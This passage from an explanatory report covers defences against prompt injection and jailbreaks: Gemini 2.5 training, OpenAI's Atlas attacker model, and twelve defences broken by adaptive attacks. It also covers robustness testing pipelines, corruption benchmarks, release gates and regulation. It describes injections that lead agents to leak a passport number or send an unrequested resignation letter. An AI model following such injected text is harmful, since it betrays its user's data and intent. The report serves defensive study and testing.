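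The loss of usefulness was larger in other models. After MixAT training, Llama 3 8B answered 40.0% of the harmless requests, down from 98.0%, and Qwen2.5-32B answered 47.2%, down from 98.8%. Both did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, which give a model little opportunity to refuse, so a developer who checked only exam scores would have missed the problem.

Generating attacks during training mattered here, as it had for images. When the developers of MixAT computed all the text attacks in advance on the original model, the "any attack" rate doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (The 12.5% differs by one behaviour from the figure in their main table.)

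### Training on a red team's attacks

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections found by an automated red team (Shi et al.). The researchers first wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private data. They then ran several attack programs against the model and inserted thousands of successful injections into the conversations. For each injection, they generated a reply that ignored it and did what the user had asked, and they trained the model on these replies. They also used reinforcement learning.

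To test the result, they reran the attack programs, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself. The attacker aimed to make the model send out a passport number by email or in a calendar event. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
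| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 points, but an attacker can choose the most effective program. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. The training worked far better against Beam Search, which adds random-looking tokens, than against TAP and Actor Critic, which write ordinary sentences. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly offset the training, since models that follow instructions better can also be easier to attack.

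The new model looked much more robust in a static test. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

They report no noticeable loss of usefulness, citing a score of 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That score was similar to those of other leading models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because there is no published score for the same model without it.

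OpenAI uses a similar method for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the injection. In one demonstration, an injection caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company did not publish attack success rates from before or after this training, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

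### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers had tested most published defences only with static test sets or generic attacks that used little computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. The new attacks used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

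| Type of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that flag attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |
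| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

AgentDojo's stock attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The same benchmark thus produced nearly opposite results depending on who wrote the attack text. Image defences were broken in a similar way from 2018 to 2020, and several of the same researchers took part in both efforts.

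Nasr and colleagues tested each of the twelve defences on the benchmarks its developers had used, with whichever attack seemed most promising, so the results cannot be used to rank the defences. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not try to measure the resources each successful attack required. They checked the successful attacks by hand because judge models can be fooled.

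On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people made attempts and one success by anyone was enough, so the result doesn't mean that a typical person beats the search. Still, it shows that a developer who relies on automated search alone can miss attacks that people will find.

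The three training defences were trained on attacks prepared by fixed rules or optimisation, and Nasr and colleagues compare them to image networks trained on weak or precomputed examples. The twelve defences did not include R2D2, embedding training or MixAT, which run attacks inside the training loop. Those methods might be more robust, but their published scores come from generic attacks and could also be too favourable.

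### Raising the attacker's cost

One reply from defenders to results like these is that a filter can be useful even if it does not stop an expert. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attempts, though adding more filters did not stop their attacks. A filter's value therefore depends on who is attacking. It may remove most of the copied jailbreaks that a public chatbot receives but do little to protect an agent with access to a company's payments.

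Defenders also argue that security rarely requires making attacks impossible. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and compares it to online scams. It aims to find attacks first and make new ones steadily harder. Shi and colleagues likewise treat training as one layer of defense among several. When they combined Gemini 2.5 with a prompt warning against revealing private data, TAP's success rate with the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, on Gemini 2.0, the rate was 10.8%. But the warning could also stop the model from sharing private information when the user wants it to.

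This argument is reasonable, but it needs cost figures, which developers rarely publish. Shi and colleagues report that creating a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. In their tests against Gemini 2.5, TAP found its best calendar attack after 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0. This count is a rough measure of effort because it shows only when the best attack appeared, but it does not suggest that training made this attack take more effort.

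### Success over repeated attempts

If each of an attacker's attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 5%, that is 40% after 10 attempts and 99.4% after 100. Some developers now publish measured rates for repeated attempts, mostly for prompt injection. The table's last column applies the formula to the measured rate for one attempt.

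| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mixed tasks | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

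The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from a February 2026 VentureBeat report. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures in the last two rows from Anthropic's system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests. The tests differ, so only the last two rows can be compared directly with each other.

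Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model faces ten situations. In one, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and in the other nine no attempt can succeed. The average success rate is 5% for one attempt and only about 10% after ten. A model with a 5% chance per attempt in every situation would reach about 40% after ten. Both models have the same single-attempt rate, so developers have to measure repeated attempts directly.

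Attack success rates also differ between products, which the average does not show. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time after 200 attempts, even with extra safeguards on.

Repeating a jailbreak attempt can also make it more likely to succeed. HarmBench has each model choose the most likely word at each step, whereas deployed chatbots usually choose words partly at random. The MixAT paper sampled ten replies to each harmful prompt at several levels of randomness. More randomness barely changed the average attack success rate, but it raised the chance that at least one of the ten replies was harmful.

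By mid-2026, developers still rarely published attack success rates for repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers and found that only Anthropic reported how the success rate grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no rate for prompt injection. On the newer test in Anthropic's July 2026 card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

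Anthropic developed that test with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. According to TechFeed, it covers 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work widely, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had left little room for improvement. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is progress against strong known attacks. But the set of attacks is fixed, so the 2.0% is a lower bound on the success rate that an attacker who studied Opus 5 could achieve in those scenarios.

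A measured attack success rate of zero also leaves some risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. By the same reasoning, its true rate could be up to one in 2,000. At that rate, someone who sent such an injection to 100,000 inboxes would succeed about 50 times, and a more skilled attacker might do better. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

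## Robustness checks in the development pipeline, 2018–2026

Surveys suggest that few organisations run attack tests on the models they build. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results.) Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

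Ten organisations chose poisoning as the one attack that would hurt them most, and two chose adversarial examples. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attacks. Siva Kumar and his co-authors proposed adding attack tests to continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests software each time a developer changes the code.

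Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. One had deliberately tested a model for weakness to attacks, and none monitored deployed models for signs of attack. Several tried to break their models by hand, which can reveal odd inputs that confuse a model but is unlikely to find input changes that must be computed using gradients. The researchers recruited freelancers through a hiring website to learn why defences were missing, so one in 21 is not a reliable estimate of how common deliberate testing for attacks is.

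More recent surveys mainly measure practitioners' concerns. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with models in production. Nineteen picked silent failures, where a model gives a wrong answer without any error message, and nine picked adversarial attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background worried more about attacks. They found no such link for a machine-learning background, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

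The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Home Office and DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, is the largest survey but also the least specific. It found that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of those had practices to manage its security risks. The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* had earlier reported that 47% of organisations using AI had no such practices. The two figures don't show a decline in such practices, because the newer one includes businesses that were only considering AI. Neither figure shows how many organisations run attack tests.

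### A check for each stage

A full attack suite is too slow to run after every code change, and some weaknesses appear only in the finished system. Developers can therefore run checks at several stages of the pipeline, with the fastest checks running most often.

| When | Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Written threat model | Gaps in the planned tests | Attackers nobody thought of |
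| Every change | Corruption and behavioural tests | Accidental damage to performance on imperfect inputs | Failures that only a search would find |
| Every candidate model | Short PGD test | Large losses of robustness | Masked gradients, small losses, other kinds of change |
| Before release | Full attack suite with masking checks | Weaknesses that the short test missed, and faulty attacks | Changes outside the budget, faults elsewhere in the system |
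| Before release, high-risk uses | Adaptive attack on the whole system | Failures in preprocessing, routing and fallback rules | Anything the testers had no time or ideas to try |
| After release | Monitoring and retesting | Shifts in the inputs, repeated probing, damage from updates | Single successful attacks that nobody reports |

The threat model comes first because it determines what the later tests should cover. Mink and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose company let clients query its models over the internet. A client who could send inputs and read the outputs could have run a black-box attack, but the engineer wasn't very worried, believing that an attacker would need to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples. A one-page threat model might have exposed this mistake before anyone wrote a test. It would list who can submit inputs, what they can change, what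 they see in return and what the worst outcome would be.

### ImageNet-C

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of how well models handle accidental damage to images. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three are types of noise, four are types of blur, four are weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects, such as JPEG compression.

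To score a network on one type of corruption, a tester adds up its error rates at the five severities and divides by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

CE = (sum of the network's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages CE over the 15 corruption types, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7%.

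A network can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on all photographs, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version that subtracts the clean error rate first. Suppose a network misclassifies 24% of clean photographs and an average of 58% in fog, while AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% and 75%. The network's CE for fog is 58/75, or 77%. Its relative CE is (58 − 24)/(75 − 43.5), or 108%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet in fog but loses more accuracy relative to its performance on clean photographs. Across the networks they tested, mCE improved greatly from AlexNet to ResNet, while relative mCE hardly changed.

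The average can also hide a high error on the one corruption that matters to a developer. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a slightly lower clean error rate than AlexNet and an mCE of 104%, but its CE for JPEG compression is 134%. For a service that receives mostly compressed photographs, the JPEG figure is more relevant than the average.

*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) calculates that a full run of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark takes 3.75 million predictions, 75 times as many as the clean validation set requires. Developers can check every change with 200 fixed photographs under all 75 conditions, which takes only 15,000 predictions and will still reveal a large drop in accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the test corruptions. Earlier studies they cite found that networks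 trained on one type of blur did not cope with other types, so a score obtained by training on the test corruptions would be a poor guide to performance on new kinds of damage.

ImageNet-P tests a classifier on sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes slightly from one frame to the next, for instance by sliding one pixel at a time. The flip probability is how often the predicted label changes between frames, so three changes in 30 steps give 10%. Since this measure needs no correct labels, a developer can also apply it to unlabelled photographs from users.

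### Do corruption tests predict resistance to attacks?

ImageNet-C measures average accuracy over image changes chosen without regard to the classifier, whereas an attack searches for the worst change for one particular classifier. The two kinds of robustness overlap only partly. Stronger attacks had already bypassed adversarial logit pairing, a defence against L∞ attacks, when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on ImageNet-P and found that it still made predictions substantially more stable under common changes such as noise and blur. A team that relied on ImageNet-P would have measured a real improvement and might have wrongly concluded that the defence stopped attackers.

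A development pipeline needs to test robustness to both corruptions and adversarial attacks, because one does not guarantee the other. ResNet-50's lower mean corruption error (mCE) came without any defence against attacks, and PGD attacks defeat standard networks of this kind almost completely. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across corruptions, but the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench's tutorial did much worse than a standard network in heavy fog.

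### Behavioural tests for text

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted ordinary software testing to language models with a method called CheckList. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as a typing error.
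- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a message about an airline, for instance, should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

A template such as "I didn't love the {thing}" produces many examples at once. Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs from the same model, so they need no labelled data.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a research model with 94.8% accuracy on a standard test set, and commercial sentiment classifiers from three companies. The table gives their failure rates.

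| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |

The last row covers a family of sentences with the same structure. The models date from 2019, so the rates are better evidence of the method's ability to find faults than of how current products perform. In one user study, the team responsible for a commercial classifier found new faults in it, even though they had already tested it extensively and customers were using it. In another, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults.

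These tests are suitable to run after every change to the model because they are quick and treat it as a black box. When developers fix a fault, they can keep its test to catch the fault if it returns. But the tester chooses the input changes in advance, and an attacker who searches for inputs that fool the model will find failures that the test templates don't cover.

### From a short attack to the whole system

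Developers should run a short attack on every model they might release, for example 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 images using a library such as ART. This is enough to catch a collapse like catastrophic overfitting, or a training run with the perturbation budget mistakenly set to 8 instead of 8/255. A model with masked gradients will pass easily, so developers should investigate a sudden rise in robust accuracy as much as a fall.

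Tools can report robustness test results alongside ordinary software faults. Talluri's AUTO-ART, for example, writes its findings in SARIF, a standard format for results from code-analysis tools.

Before release, the developer runs a full attack suite such as AutoAttack and checks for gradient masking, for example by confirming that PGD beats FGSM and that a very large perturbation budget reduces accuracy to zero. If a check fails, the developer has to fix the attack before drawing any conclusion about the model.

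When a successful attack would do serious harm and someone has a motive to try one, the last test before release is an adaptive attack on the complete system. Separate tests of Gmail's malware scanners, for example, would not have revealed the routing weakness in Magika. An adaptive test takes skilled people days or weeks and produces a list of successful attacks. The list may be short because the system is robust or because the testers were not good enough, so the report should also state how long they worked, what they knew and what they tried.

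### After release

Of the 30 practitioners surveyed by Abdelkader and colleagues, 19 learned of faulty models through user feedback and 16 through monitoring tools. User feedback is a poor way to detect evasion, because a seller whose banned photograph got past a filter has no reason to complain. Statistical monitoring can also miss evasion. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that the team sometimes compared current data with data from a month earlier, which could reveal a large number of unusual inputs but would probably miss a single altered file.

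Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that teams test their monitoring by running the attacks they fear most against their own systems and checking that someone could trace each one in the logs. A query attack that sends 5,000 nearly identical images should be easy to see, but a transfer attack may need only one submission and leave nothing unusual to find.

Machine learning models are harder to repair than ordinary software. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that even basic measures, such as rejecting invalid inputs and patching known flaws, are seriously difficult to apply to machine learning. A programmer can often fix a fault by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a model on an image that fooled it can alter every weight. The model may then classify that image correctly but fail on others it used to handle.

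A model therefore has to go through the pipeline again after retraining, a change in preprocessing, or a switch to lower-precision arithmetic. It also needs retesting when attackers learn more about it, for example through the publication of Magika's weights, even if the model is unchanged.

### A release gate for an image classifier

Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to find photographs of banned goods. Sellers can alter their photographs and see whether the site accepts them. The developers started from a network with public weights, so they assume white-box attackers. They set an L∞ budget of 4/255 and test pasted logos and borders separately, since sellers have no reason to keep their changes faint.

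A seller gains only when a banned item gets through, so robust accuracy here is the share of banned photographs that the classifier still flags under attack. If 2% of the site's photographs show banned goods, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 useful ones. The developers therefore collect 10,000 photographs of banned goods for the release test and fix 1,000 of them for the shorter one. They use these rules:

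| Stage | Test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 200 photographs under 75 corruptions | Investigate if the error rate for any corruption type rises by more than 5 points |
| Every candidate | 20-step PGD, 1,000 photographs | Reject if the results show a drop from the current model |
| Release | AutoAttack and masking checks, 10,000 photographs | Accept only if the results rule out a drop of more than one point |

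Whether the last two rules work depends on how precisely the tests measure robust accuracy. For a measured share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% robust accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.0 points with 1,000 test images and ±1.0 point with 10,000. If the 200 banned photographs had been a random sample, the interval would have been ±6.8 points.

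A simpler rule would reject any candidate that scored at least one point below the current model. Suppose the two are equally robust and the developers test each on a separate set of 1,000 photographs. With so few images, sampling noise gives the difference between the scores a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the rule would reject the candidate about 32% of the time. About 18% of the time, it would also accept a candidate that was really three points worse.

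### Comparing two models on the same images

The noise shrinks if both models face the same photographs, because an easy or difficult photograph then affects both scores. Each model gets its own attack. Suppose the short test gives:

| | Candidate resists | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model resists | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Current model fails | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

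Only the 60 photographs on which the models differ carry information about which is better. If b is the number that only the current model resists and c the number that only the candidate resists, the change in robust accuracy is roughly

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c)/n

Here the measured change is −2.0 points, give or take 1.5, so the true change probably lies between −3.5 and −0.5, and the developers reject the candidate. If they had obtained the same two scores on separate sets of photographs, the interval would have been ±4.3 points and they could not have ruled out an improvement. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such tables, gives the probability that a fair coin would split 60 photographs at least as unevenly as 40 to 20, which is between 1% and 2%.

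Testing two models on the same photographs reduces the number needed, especially when the models usually agree. If they differ on 6% of photographs, measuring a change to within one point takes about 2,300 photographs, compared with about 18,400 for each model on separate sets. A candidate with a different architecture might differ on 20%, which would raise the number from 2,300 to about 7,700.

The short test rejects a candidate only when there is evidence of a drop. Used alone, that rule would reward careless testing, since a test with very few images rarely provides such evidence. The release test therefore requires evidence that a loss of more than one point is unlikely. Suppose that, out of 10,000 photographs, a second candidate fails on 300 that the current model resists and resists 260 on which the current model fails. The change is −0.4 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +0.1,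 so the candidate passes. If each model had been tested on a separate set of photographs, the interval would have reached −1.8 and the candidate would have failed.

Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates its score. If any two of 20 equally robust candidates get different results on 6% of the 1,000 photographs, the best will beat the group's average by about one point through luck. The release test should therefore use photographs that were not used to choose the candidate, which in this example rules out the 1,000 from the short test.

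These intervals describe how much the score would vary with other photographs under the same attack. They don't account for the possibility that the attack is weak. With enough photographs, a score can have a narrow interval even if a longer attack would reduce it to zero.

### Making failures reproducible

When a candidate fails, its developers need to reproduce the failure before they can fix it. A random starting point, a new library version or a different default number of restarts can change the result. A record for the release test might contain:

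```
model       checksum of the weights, preprocessing included
images      banned-goods test set, version 7, list of image numbers
attack      AutoAttack standard version, exact code commit
budget      L-infinity, 4/255, pixel values from 0 to 1
seed        20260914
software    framework and driver versions, 32-bit arithmetic
```

The seed determines the sequence of random numbers, so a second run starts from the same points. But some operations on graphics cards add numbers in a varying order, and after many steps the tiny differences can lead an attack to a different image. The developers should also save each altered photograph that succeeded, so that anyone can confirm the failure with a single prediction. The file format must keep full precision, because rounding pixels to 256 levels or compressing the image may remove the change that fooled the model.

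A static test set of saved photographs is useful for checking whether an old failure has returned, but not for measuring a new model's robust accuracy. A fixed seed makes two runs comparable, but a model may resist the attack from one starting point and fail from another, so the release test should include several new seeds and record them.

### What standards and laws require

Outside rules provide vocabulary, methods and duties, but leave the choice of attack and pass mark to the developer.

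| Document | Binding? | Names a particular test? | Sets a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | No | No, it describes attacks and defences | No |
| Dioptra, NIST's testbed | No | No, the user chooses the attacks | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | No | No, it describes families of methods | No |
| UK AI Security Code of Practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | No | No, they ask for security testing | No |
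| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No, it names adversarial examples as a threat | No |

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers a shared list of attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities, which helps them define the threat model. Dioptra is free software that runs attacks and defences on a model and records the inputs and settings so that others can repeat the experiment.

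ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods, such as robustness proofs. A company could follow both parts and still choose a perturbation budget so small that almost any network would pass.

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) describes the UK code, whose 13 voluntary principles run from secure design to the end of a system's life. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, is partly based on the code. Of 50 companies that sell AI security services, 92% knew of the code and half referred to it when creating or selling their services. Penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, was among their most common services. Buyers can't tell from the term whether the testers will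 compute adversarial examples or only probe the servers around the model.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. The provider of such a system would have to put the release gate's one-point margin in writing before the results came in, and be able to defend it as suitable for the system's purpose.

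These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

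The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for turning Article 15 into technical requirements. Once the EU has officially listed a harmonised standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Late standards were one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. Talluri cites an analysis by Panfili and colleagues that found legal problems in matching the article's wording to researchers' use of "robustness". His own tool links its test results to the AI Act and NIST's risk framework. Such links can help a provider organise its evidence, but they cannot show that a robust accuracy of 60% is "appropriate", because neither document gives a figure for comparison.
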